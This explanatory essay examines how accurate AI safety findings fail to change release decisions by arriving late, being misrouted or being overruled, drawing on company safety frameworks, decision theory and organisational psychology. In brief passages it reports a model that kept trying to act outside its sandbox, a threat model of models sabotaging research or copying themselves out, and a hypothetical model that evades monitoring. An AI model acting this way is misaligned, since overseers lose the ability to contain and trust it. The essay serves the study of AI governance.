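# Coordination neglect: accurate safety findings that arrive too late to change a deployment decision

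## What coordination neglect means and how an AI release is decided

Coordination neglect, a term from the study of organizations, is the tendency to plan how to divide a job but neglect how to combine the results. It matters in artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, divide safety work among many people. Some train a model, others test it for dangerous abilities, others build protections, and a few executives decide whether to release it. A safety finding (a test result, observation or expert judgment indicating that a system carries a particular risk) has to get from the people who made it to the people who decide.

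A correct safety finding can fail to change a release decision. A tester may find that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, but only a week after the company has promised the model to its customers. Or the tester may report the problem in time, but to a manager who has no power to stop the launch. In both cases, the company pays for good tests that find a real problem, then releases the model anyway. This can happen without anyone hiding anything or acting in bad faith.

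### Four habits that get in the way of coordination

*Coordination neglect* (Heath and Staudenmayer, 2000) starts from the fact that an organization has to divide a large task and then integrate the parts. People's everyday ideas about organizing focus on dividing the task. The paper traces the resulting neglect of coordination to four habits.

Partition focus means concentrating on dividing a task and neglecting how the pieces will be put back together. An editor shows it by assigning the twelve chapters of a handbook to twelve authors, each with a deadline, and leaving no time to make the chapters consistent. Component focus means concentrating on one part of a system whose parts depend on one another, often by investing in ever more specialized parts. A car maker that spends its whole budget on a stronger engine may find that the gearbox cannot take the force.

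The other two habits are communicating too little while integrating work and translating too little between specialists. Heath and Staudenmayer blame the first on the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something you know, which economists had already measured in experiments. For example, an engineer might leave the night shift a note to "watch the pressure" without realizing that they won't know what she means. The problem is worse between specialists because each field has its own language. When a statistician reports that "the interval includes zero", a marketing manager might wrongly conclude that the product has no effect.

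None of this requires bad motives. Foss (2010), in *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm*, complained that textbooks name coordination and motivation as the two basic problems of organization but give 95% of their space to motivation, although highly motivated people often fail to coordinate. A commenter on Foss's post fairly objected that people call any mismatch a coordination problem, when the cause may be missing knowledge, a different reading of the priorities or a conflict of interest. That objection applies with some force to AI companies, which earn money by releasing models. Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012), in *The team scaling fallacy*, later studied one measurable part of coordination neglect, the tendency to underestimate how efficiency declines as teams grow.

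Heath and Staudenmayer wrote about organizations in general, so applying their account to safety findings is an extension, and their paper is not evidence that AI companies make these mistakes. It does suggest where to look for them. A company might have separate teams test for biological, cyber and deception risks but assign nobody to read the three reports together. It might pay for a much better test without changing how the results reach the chief executive. And the executive who has to act on a tester's "40% success with tool access, up from 12%" may not understand what it means.

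### A release, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's safety procedure in enough detail for a reader to follow a release from beginning to end. It covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Training comes first. During training, engineers save versions of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Testers often receive a checkpoint because the final model does not exist yet, so their findings apply to a version that the company will keep changing.

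Every model covered by the procedure goes through automated tests, for which OpenAI sets warning levels in advance. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside evaluators, who often have only days or weeks to work. A deep dive is the slowest way to gather evidence, and it starts last if the committee waits to read the automated results before asking for one.

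The next step is to put safeguards in place, which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, and restricting who gets access. A model that crosses OpenAI's High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI has committed to start building safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal verdict, which is a sensible way to gain time. A Safeguards Report then goes to the same committee, which can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend different conditions or stronger protections. Its members are to keep such requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

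The committee can only recommend. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and also appoints the committee's members for one-year terms. The chief executive may decide without the committee, which has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described that board committee as having authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. So decision rights, meaning the authority to approve, delay or stop a release, lie mostly with one executive and the board. A junior tester's finding must pass through a report, a committee discussion and a briefing to reach them, and it can lose detail at each step. However, any employee may raise a concern about a breach of the policy, and the committee can fast-track an urgent risk.

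OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, provides for monitoring after launch through automated detection, human review and investigations. OpenAI also commits to considering every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, unless it plans to release a more capable model within a month. When a new release is that close, a finding about the old model may matter mainly for its successor.

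Other companies have different arrangements, some of them less specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. All twelve policies include some provision for accountability. Eight set conditions for halting development, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. A tester with an alarming result at one of the other three companies could not point to a written condition for stopping the launch.

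### When the decision hardens

To affect a release, a finding may have to arrive before the dated and signed formal approval. The commitment point is the moment after which a decision becomes much harder to change, whether or not anyone has formally made it. The decision window is the time between the first moment a finding could exist and the commitment point.

A company can bring the commitment point forward through ordinary business decisions, such as announcing a date, signing contracts with customers who build their own products around the new model, booking advertising, briefing journalists and reserving computing capacity. Each of these makes the release harder to delay. Nobody involved thinks of them as safety decisions, and the people who make them may never meet the testers.

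In a hypothetical release, testers get a usable checkpoint on day 1, and the chief executive is due to approve the launch on day 40. On day 25 the sales team signs contracts with a fixed start date, so the decision window is 24 days long, although formal approval is 39 days away. If the test takes 20 days, and drafting, review and waiting for a meeting take another 10, the finding reaches the chief executive on day 31. That is nine days before the formal decision but six days after the commitment point. Cutting a week from either the test or the later steps would have delivered the finding on day 24, before the contracts were signed.

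Outsiders cannot easily tell how strongly such commitments bind in practice. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that on September 1, 2026, OpenAI officials told reporters that a model called Astra needed additional safety measures before launch, and that the company planned to offer it "soon" to a limited group. The officials declined to give specifics, and "soon" creates a much weaker expectation than a date. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had named a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so public expectation evidently does not always determine whether a model is released.

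The form of the release also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release and access for selected users only among the options. A company that starts with a few hundred users makes a small commitment first and a large one later, so a finding that arrives too late for the first can still affect the second.

### Why internal use can come too early for the tests

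In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a model just before its public launch is too late. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company. METR names three ways this could happen. Thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Employees may misuse a model that few people know exists. The model itself may pursue goals its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself outside the company. A test run after internal use begins cannot prevent harm that use has already caused.

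METR also distinguishes risks that a company can reverse from those it cannot, which affects where the commitment point falls. If a company withdraws a model from public service or forbids its staff to use it, the corresponding risk stops. But once the weights exist, someone can steal them, even after training has ended. For theft, the company's last easy chance to change course comes before it trains the model. METR asked for forecasts of what a model will be able to do, dangerous-capability tests before widespread internal use at the latest, and better security, monitoring and disclosure. It did not want to abolish testing before release.

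Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, also creates commitment because people come to rely on the model. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 worth of model time a day at list prices, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's *The work now within reach* puts the research organization's use at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Withdrawing a model from such a workforce delays the next model, even if no customer has seen the withdrawn one yet.

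In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal deployment of an experimental model that kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It later resumed limited internal use with better safeguards, as NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports. An OpenAI employee quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* took it as a good sign that the company took down a "well loved system" "at expense to internal acceleration". The episode supports the view that internal deployment creates a real commitment, but one a company can reverse. However, OpenAI found the problem through use, after the internal deployment that the finding might have prevented.

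Outsiders have little chance to catch what a company misses while it is using a model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight of internal use as limited. After a public release, by contrast, visible problems often push companies to make improvements, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment as an open question. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review safeguards before extensive internal use, but Transformer notes that the law sets no minimum standard for what they do.

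OpenAI has since started checking its models earlier. It now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. If the reviews work as described, testers have a deadline before internal use as well as one before launch.

### Late, misrouted and overruled findings

A tester's accurate finding that a model can break into well-defended company networks could have three different histories.

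A finding is late if a tester finishes after the commitment point. The remedy is more time, which can come from earlier access for testers, faster tests, or a rule that nobody signs contracts before the results are in. A finding is misrouted if the tester finishes with weeks to spare but her report goes to a product manager who cannot delay a launch, or to an executive who cannot tell from it how serious the problem is. More time would not help in that case. The report needs a named recipient with the authority and knowledge to act, and a working route for escalation, which means passing a finding to someone with more authority.

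In the remaining history, the chief executive reads the report in time and understands it, but overrules the finding and launches anyway, perhaps because a competitor's model already does the same or because the revenue matters more. Better scheduling and clearer reports cannot help, and only a change in decision rights or in the executive's incentives would, such as a board that uses its power to reverse the executive's decisions. Coordination neglect explains late and misrouted findings, but an overruled finding is closer to Foss's motivation problem. Sometimes overruling a finding is not a problem, since a decision-maker may have good reasons to accept a risk.

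Real cases mix these. A report that sits with the wrong manager for a month becomes late. An executive who receives a finding after the contracts are signed may only pretend to weigh it, so that the minutes record a considered decision to proceed. If the same finding, with the same evidence, would have changed the decision a month earlier, the problem was timing, whatever the minutes record. Often nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have.

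### Warnings that turn out to be wrong

So far the tester has always been right, but the people in the meeting do not know that. For example, OpenAI concluded on August 7, 2026 that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened monitoring and security for work on Astra, and many workloads remained paused until they met the new standard (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached that level. For the 25 days in between, the company took these precautions without knowing whether they were needed. If the further tests had shown otherwise, the same precautions would now look like an expensive false alarm.

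Companies sometimes accept that drawback deliberately. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule it out. Such cases may become more common. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI that can do AI research was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like.

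Working faster also makes findings less accurate, so a company that demands them earlier will get some that are wrong. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, said the extra days had improved the tests, and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Accident inquiries collect the ignored warnings that proved right, because the inquiries only happen after an accident. A rule of stopping for every warning would look excellent if judged on those cases alone. Its downside is stopping for warnings that prove wrong, which leave much less of a record. Successful warnings are also hard to count, because if the company repairs the model and nothing happens, nobody can be sure that anything would have.

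## Why delay and routing can make a correct finding worthless in theory

Decision theorists measure the worth of a finding by its value of information. *Information Systems in Management Science* defines this as the difference between business outcomes with and without the information. Ronald Howard gave the idea a standard treatment in 1966. By this measure, a tester's finding can be true, alarming and expensive to produce, and still be worth nothing because everyone would have done the same without it.

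Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive the same result for companies that test AI products already in use. If a company cannot adjust its repairs to what the tests reveal, because it has no engineers to spare or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the testing program is worth nothing and its costs make it a net loss. They also studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for a recruiting firm. From late March to August 2026, reviewers scored a new batch of its interviews about every two weeks, but code that changed its behavior reached production only on April 12, July 16 and July 29. A fault spotted in early May might therefore have waited ten weeks for a fix. Zhang and Esposito did not test their proposition on these data, and the gap between the April and July changes may have had an innocent explanation, such as a lack of faults worth fixing.

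### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to launch a model that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Launching gains 20 if the model is sound and loses 100 if it is flawed, while not launching gives 0. The units could be millions of dollars, with harm to outsiders included. A test can show for certain whether the model has the flaw.

- Launching blind is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.
- Knowing first is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, because the company launches the sound model and cancels the flawed one.
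- The finding is worth 18 − 8 = 10.

The 10 is an average. The test saves 100 in the one case in ten where it finds a flaw. In the other nine it saves nothing, because the company launches as it would have anyway.

Real tests make mistakes. If this one catches 80% of flaws but also flags 20% of sound models, a company that launches only after a clean result can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 12.4, so the test is worth 4.4. If it still catches 80% of flaws but flags more than about 44% of sound models, the company does better to launch despite the alarm, and the test is worth nothing.

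Now suppose the flaw causes the same 100 of harm gradually, at 10 a week for ten weeks. The company can withdraw the model at any time, which stops all further harm but costs 15, in refunds and broken contracts for example. A finding that arrives *t* weeks after launch leaves 100 − 10*t* of harm to prevent, so withdrawing saves 85 − 10*t*. The flaw exists only one time in ten, so the finding is worth a tenth of that on average, or 8.5 − *t*.

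The finding is worth 6.5 in week 2 and 0.5 in week 8. After week 8.5, less than 15 of harm remains, so the loss from withdrawal would exceed the harm it prevented, and nobody would act on the finding even though it is still true.

Launching reduces the value of a finding by 1.5, from 10 just before launch to 8.5 just after, because there is a one-in-ten chance of paying the withdrawal cost. Signing contracts before launch would cause the same reduction if breaking them cost 15. If canceling the launch cost more than 100, the company would launch a model it knew to be flawed.

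Health economists ran into this problem with clinical trials. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) points out that earlier calculations excluded a trial's own patients from those who could benefit from its results, but not the patients treated outside the trial during recruitment, follow-up and analysis. Excluding them too lowers the estimated value of trials and favors smaller ones. Similarly, in the AI example, the error-prone test described above, worth 4.4 before launch, is worth more than a perfect test whose results arrive more than 4.1 weeks after launch.

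Assuming steady harm is generous to late findings. If criminals do most of their damage with a flawed model in its first week, a finding in week 2 is already nearly worthless. On the other hand, the example covers only this launch and leaves out any value a late finding has for improving the next model.

### When it pays to hold a launch

The company could also wait for the result. Suppose each week of waiting lowers the payoff by 2, whether or not the model is sound, and a sound model still gains the full 20 when it launches. Suppose too that the result takes *t* weeks whatever the company does. Holding the launch and then releasing only a sound model is worth 18 − 2*t*. Launching at once and withdrawing a flawed model when the result arrives is worth 8 from launching without the result plus 8.5 − *t* from the later finding, or 16.5 − *t*. Holding is therefore better only if the result is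 due in less than 1.5 weeks.

Some releases are irreversible. Assume that once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A finding that arrives after launch then changes nothing, so launching at once is worth 8 however soon the result comes. Holding the release is worth 18 − 2*t*, so it is the better choice if the result takes less than five weeks.

| Weeks until the result | Hold, then launch if sound | Launch now, withdraw if flawed | Launch now, cannot withdraw |
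|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 13.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 10.5 | 8 |

If the test takes three weeks, the company should launch the reversible product and hold the irreversible one, even though the model, the flaw and the test are the same for both.

These choices match those health authorities face with a new treatment. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, they can adopt it without further research, adopt it and run a trial, or delay it and run a trial. Eckermann and Willan (2007) showed in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (health technology assessment) that once the authority has adopted the treatment, a cost of reversing the decision lowers the value of information. The withdrawal cost of 15 has that effect in the AI example. Eckermann and Willan's *The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment* (2008) returns to the benefit of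 waiting for evidence before committing.

The example depends on numbers that nobody at an AI company knows well. If the chance of a flaw were 1%, the finding would be worth 1 before launch, and even an irreversible release would justify only half a week's wait. Two executives who agree about everything else could disagree tenfold about how long to hold a launch. *Information Systems in Management Science* calls the definition straightforward but its application to real situations "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The example is more useful for identifying what matters (the remaining harm, the loss from reversing a launch, and the loss from waiting) than for setting a date. It also omits that launching can produce evidence faster, because thousands of users may find in a day what a few testers would find in a month.

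### Reports waiting for a reviewer

After a test is run, someone has to read the report, check it and decide what it means, which adds to the delay. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks companies to state how long their teams had to consider results before deployment.

Much of the delay may be time spent waiting for review. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one reviewer takes reports in the order they arrive. Reports arrive at random, averaging λ a week, and review times vary, but the reviewer can get through an average of μ a week. If λ is smaller than μ, a report takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) weeks from its arrival to the end of its review.

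With capacity for 10 reviews a week and 8 arrivals, a report takes an average of 1/(10 − 8), or half a week. With 9.5 arrivals, it takes 1/(10 − 9.5), or two weeks. A 19% increase in reports quadruples the delay because a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has almost no slack, so the backlog takes a long time to clear when several reports arrive together. At the higher load, about 14% of reports take more than four weeks, compared with roughly one in 3,000 at the lower load.

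These delays can change the right decision in the launch example, even if the test itself takes no time. When the review takes half a week, holding the reversible launch is worth 17 and launching at once is worth 16, so the company should wait. When the reviewer is slightly busier and the review takes two weeks, holding is worth 14 and launching at once is worth 14.5, so the company should launch at once, although the model and the test are the same.

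Running more tests can therefore delay a company's findings. *From More to Better* (2026), a discussion of experiments and evaluation in digital products, observes that each additional evaluation helps cover new failures but makes the results harder to interpret as a whole. It recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in decisions. The results of a test of one debugging task may only need to reach the developers who can fix the weakness, while the results of a test for a rare but damaging failure might be enough to block a launch. Sorting tests this way would keep reports meant for developers out of the executives' queue. Reviewing urgent reports first also helps, but somebody must recognize the urgency before anyone has reviewed the report.

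The formula probably understates the delay before a big launch because it assumes that reports arrive at random. When every team has the same deadline, reports pile up in the final days. However, a committee that expects the backlog can borrow reviewers from another team, which the formula doesn't allow for.

A faster review also helps little if the engineers who would fix the problem are busy. Zhang and Esposito suggest looking at where findings are held up. If they are held up waiting for someone to make the repair, repair capacity is scarcer than information, and the company would gain more from another engineer than from another test. However, scarce capacity can also make a finding more valuable. A team that can fix only one of two faults before launch benefits from knowing which is worse, which it would not need to know if it could fix both without giving up other work.

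### What layers of management add

Reviewers in a large company report to other people, who also need time to read. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modeled managers as processors with limited capacity and measured the delay between when an organization receives information and when it acts on it. He worked out which arrangement of managers minimizes this delay.

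Say a company has 56 test reports and wants to find the most serious one. Each manager can read one report, or one colleague's summary, per unit of time, and remembers only the most serious item so far. One manager working alone takes 56 units. With eight managers, each first reads seven reports. Four of them then pass their most serious item to the other four, who compare it with their own. Two of those four pass their result to the other two, and one of the last two passes its result to the other, who then has the answer.

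That takes 7 units of reading and 3 rounds of comparison, or 10 in all. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) gives Radner's minimum delay for *N* items and *P* managers as *N*/*P* + log₂ *P*, where log₂ *P* is the number of times the group can be halved until one manager is left. This form of the formula applies only when *P* is a power of two and *N* is a multiple of *P*. In this arrangement the top manager reads raw reports like everyone else and receives summaries directly from three levels of the organization.

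More conventional hierarchies are slower. If seven managers read eight reports each and then all report to one boss, the boss waits 8 units and then takes 7 more to read their summaries, for a total of 15. A pyramid of seven managers in which every superior has two subordinates takes 18. Adding managers saves time only up to a point, even in Radner's arrangement. With 64 reports, 8 managers need 11 units and 32 managers need 7, but 64 managers also need 7, because the extra round of comparison takes as long as the reading it saves.

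Radner's fastest arrangement suits a single batch of information. Dewatripont and Bolton (1994), in *The firm as a communication network*, modeled organizations in which absorbing messages takes time and people get faster by specializing in one type of information. In their model, involving several people is worthwhile when specialization saves more time than communication takes, and a manager should delegate only when overloaded. The efficient networks are centralized, and items of information tend to pass through about the same number of people on the way to the top.

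*Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) gives a small example in which the two models recommend different structures for the same work. One person reading a batch of four items takes 4 units of time and can start a new batch every 4 units. Radner's arrangement uses two people, finishes a batch in 3 units and can start a new one every 3. Dewatripont and Bolton's uses three people, two who read the items and a third who reads only their summaries. It takes 4 units to finish a batch but can start a new one every 2. A company that organizes its safety reviews to handle a steady flow of routine results may therefore be slower to process an alarming result that arrives the week before a launch.

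As an organization grows, processing delay crowds out recent information, which Van Zandt and Radner (1999) list as one of the disadvantages of size in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*. By the time a large organization has combined everything it knows, some of that information is out of date. Garicano and Prat note that in models of this type, companies remove layers of management when their surroundings change faster, because a perfect summary of old information is of little use. A finding about a checkpoint can go out of date in the same way.

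The mathematics also requires a task that managers can do in pieces, such as finding the largest of a set of numbers. Safety findings often need to be considered together, and partition focus makes managers likely to assess them separately. For example, one report might conclude that a model is moderately good at breaking into computer networks, and another that it sometimes evades monitoring. Together they might justify stopping the launch, but neither may be the worst item in its pile, in which case neither gets past the first manager.

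### Findings that get lost on the way

In Radner's model, managers never make mistakes. Schulte and Grüner studied what happens when each comparison carries some chance that a manager will discard the more serious item and keep the other. Of the three hierarchies they compared, Radner's fast hierarchy was both the quickest and the most accurate.

Under the model's assumptions, if every comparison is right nine times in ten, Radner's arrangement still picks the most serious of the 56 reports only 49% of the time. The figure is 44% when seven managers report to one boss, and 16% when one manager reads everything, because a report read early has to survive dozens of comparisons. The model assumes that managers are as likely to misjudge an enormous difference as a trivial one. This assumption is harsh, and a truly alarming report would presumably do better.

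Losses like these reduce a finding's value, as delay does. Suppose a finding passes through three handovers, from tester to report, from report to committee and from committee to chief executive, and each preserves the important point 80% of the time. The point gets through intact about 51% of the time, so a finding worth 6.5 in week 2 is then worth about 3.3. Delivering it a week earlier would raise that to 3.8, while making each handover 95% reliable would raise it to 5.6. This company would gain more from a better route than from a faster test. A finding sent to the wrong people is worth nothing to the decision, however early it arrives.

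### When problems and meetings miss each other

The models so far assume that someone has a decision to make and that information flows toward it. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) doubted that many organizations work this way. They drew on seven studies of universities to describe "organized anarchies", in which goals are inconsistent, members don't fully understand how the organization's work produces its results, and people drift in and out of decisions.

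"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" describes an organization as four fairly independent streams, each with its own timetable: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice. It compares a meeting to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The outcome depends on what else is in the can and how soon somebody empties it.

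Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten choices, ten decision-makers and twenty problems. The choices and problems appear at set times during the first ten of twenty periods. Each problem attaches to whichever open choice seems closest to completion, and each decision-maker decides where to put energy in the same way. The organization makes a choice once the energy spent on it is enough for all the problems attached to it. The researchers ran 324 versions, varying the workload, the distribution of energy among decision-makers, and the rules about which problems and people could join which choices.

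On average, the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. There were two ways to decide without solving a problem. In a decision by oversight, the organization makes the choice before any problem is attached to it. A release committee does this if it approves a launch on Monday and the tester's report arrives on Wednesday. In a decision by flight, the problems move to another choice, which makes the original one easy to settle. For example, the committee might refer a worrying result to a review of next year's safeguards and then approve the launch because nothing left on the agenda prevents it.

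In simulated organizations with a hierarchy, important choices resolved problems less often than unimportant ones. Of the choices that came up early, 86% of the important ones went through by oversight or flight, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones. Arriving late roughly halved a low-ranking problem's chance of a solution, to 25%, but barely changed a high-ranking problem's chance (46% early, 44% late). This suggests that a late finding is most likely to be lost when the company has already classed that type of risk as minor.

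At a moderate workload, only 4% of choices solved any problems when every problem could attach to every choice, compared with 60% when each problem belonged to one particular choice. This favors tying a safety test to a specific launch decision in advance. But limiting each problem to one choice tended to leave problems waiting longer without a decision to attach to, and in most cases the organization also took longer to decide.

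How much of this applies to an AI company is debatable. The percentages depend on rules that Cohen and colleagues chose, so we shouldn't expect a real committee to produce the same ones. A company with a written release procedure and a fixed committee is less anarchic than a university of the 1970s. But its staff do not fully understand how their models work, and outside testers may take part for only a few days. Cohen and colleagues thought their description fitted almost any organization some of the time.

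### Findings that nobody intends to use

None of these models can explain why a finding is overruled. The managers in Radner's model and in Dewatripont and Bolton's all want the same thing, and Garicano and Prat's survey separates such research on coordination from research on conflicting aims. Cohen and colleagues' garbage can model was meant to describe choice without consistent shared goals, but its simulated participants only distribute their effort. They never understand a warning and reject it because a delay would hurt their interests.

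Suppose that, in the worked example, most of the harm from a flawed launch falls on people outside the company, so the chief executive personally gains 5 from launching a flawed model and 0 from canceling it. She will launch regardless of what the test shows. Even a perfect finding that reaches her before launch is worth nothing to her, and the loss of 100 still happens.

Her company might still pay for the test. In 1981, Martha Feldman and March, who had helped devise the garbage can model, argued that organizations use information as a symbol and a signal as well as a basis for choice. According to a summary of their argument on the management blog Eight to Late (2012), decision-makers may put great effort into gathering information and then ignore it when they choose. The volume of information makes them look competent before anyone reads it. An AI company could benefit in the same way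 from publishing a long safety report with each model.

Outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that tests for show from one whose honest findings keep arriving late, because both run good tests that don't affect the launch. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to state which decisions a result will inform and which outcomes would trigger a specific action, such as canceling a launch or redesigning the model. Writing this down before the test begins would make the two kinds of company easier to tell apart, because outsiders could later compare what the company did with what it said it would do. If a result meets the condition for canceling a launch and the company launches anyway, it has to explain whether the finding was late, misrouted or overruled.

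## Experiments on how people treat late information and bad news

In models of queues and hierarchies, people are assumed to pass on what they know and act on what they hear. Psychologists and management researchers have tested both assumptions since the 1970s, usually by giving students unwelcome news and recording what they do with it. Few of these experiments involve safety, and none of those described here took place in an AI company. Together, though, they cover everyone who handles a finding, from the tester who writes the report to the executive who decides on the launch.

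### Reluctance to pass on bad news

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser. While a participant worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was out of the room, should call home for some good news or some bad news. An actor playing that other participant arrived shortly afterwards. Of 36 participants, 35 mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% also said it was good, but when it was bad, only 26% said it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

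Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. In Rosen and Tesser's experiment, nearly everyone delivered the message but left out the unpleasant part. Fear of a boss cannot explain this result, because Rosen and Tesser designed the task to exclude obvious rewards or punishments for the messenger, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. A tester could do the same by telling a launch manager that the report is ready without mentioning its findings.

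Two years later, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague found that the reluctance depends on who is listening. When participants met a bystander, 85% told him that a call had come for someone else and whether the news was good or bad. When they met that person instead, all of them relayed good news but only half relayed bad news. If this carries over to companies, a worrying result may be widely known among the testers before anyone tells the manager whose launch it threatens.

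Later researchers have repeated the basic finding several times. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) reports it in 165 pairs of women, for both close friends and strangers. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) tested it outside the laboratory. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt and counted how many the finders returned. Except in Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important. This is discouraging, because important messages are the ones a company most needs to hear.

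Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to share bad news. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time. Among the 309 students analyzed, average reluctance to share the score was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did. The results of the 2013 experiment, in which participants delivered real messages, were more consistent with people protecting their own image. That explanation seems more relevant to a company, because testers may worry less about an executive's feelings than about a friend's.

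People who deliver bad news risk being disliked for it. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which participants imagined hearing the result of a skin biopsy from one nurse while another nurse waited to schedule a follow-up appointment. Bad results lowered participants' liking for the nurse who delivered them, but not for the other nurse. The effect was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, as it often is for an executive who thinks a model is ready.

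These experiments mostly left participants free to keep quiet, whereas a tester's job is to report. Head and colleagues gave 35 students the role of a middle manager and told them to pass budget decisions to their subordinates. The students chose to deliver bad news face to face significantly more often than by memo or telephone, although the researchers had expected them to prefer memos. Head and colleagues also cite a 1979 experiment by Cynthia Fisher in which superiors gave feedback faster when a subordinate had performed poorly. A clear duty to report may therefore overcome much of the mum effect. However, both experiments studied superiors giving bad news to subordinates, whereas testers have to report safety findings to people above them.

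### Reporting on troubled software projects

Software researchers have studied how people report bad news upward, because expensive projects often fail after people working on them have noticed the problems. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) gave participants a description of a failing project and varied how much harm silence would do and how badly people on the project had behaved. In their model, a person first decides that the bad news ought to be reported, then that reporting it is her own responsibility, and only then becomes willing to report it. The model explained 24% of the variation in willingness to report.

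Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, ran a nearly exact replication. As in the original study, participants who thought the news ought to come out felt more responsible for reporting it inside the company. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the opposite of the original result. Seeing a bigger risk did not reliably make people think they should report it, and wrongdoing had no significant effect on their sense of responsibility. Petter and colleagues suggest that well-known company scandals, and the laws that followed, may have changed how people think about reporting.

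Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, tested the effect of the time left before delivery. Students imagined being on a team that had found a serious defect in software promised to an important customer. Half learned that delivery was one month away, and half that it was twelve months away. In some versions, an outside vendor had built the faulty part. Park analyzed the answers of 159 people after dropping 33 others, mostly because they had misread the scenario or left questions blank.

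Urgency made students more willing to report the defect, but only indirectly, by strengthening their sense that the news should be reported and that they were responsible for reporting it. Multiplying the coefficients in Park's statistical model gives an increase in willingness of about an eighth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of perceived urgency. Being able to blame the vendor had about twice that effect. The vendor effect is little help to an AI company whose own staff built the model, because reporting a flaw there often means reporting a colleague's work.

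The effect of urgency may be larger than Park measured. Students with twelve months to go rated the urgency at about 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.4 for those with one month, so the experiment compared urgent projects with very urgent ones. The published version, *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008), advises managers to stress how little time remains to fix defects. That is sensible while time remains. The students could still save the delivery date by speaking up, but a tester who gets her result after the contracts are signed may see less point in speaking up.

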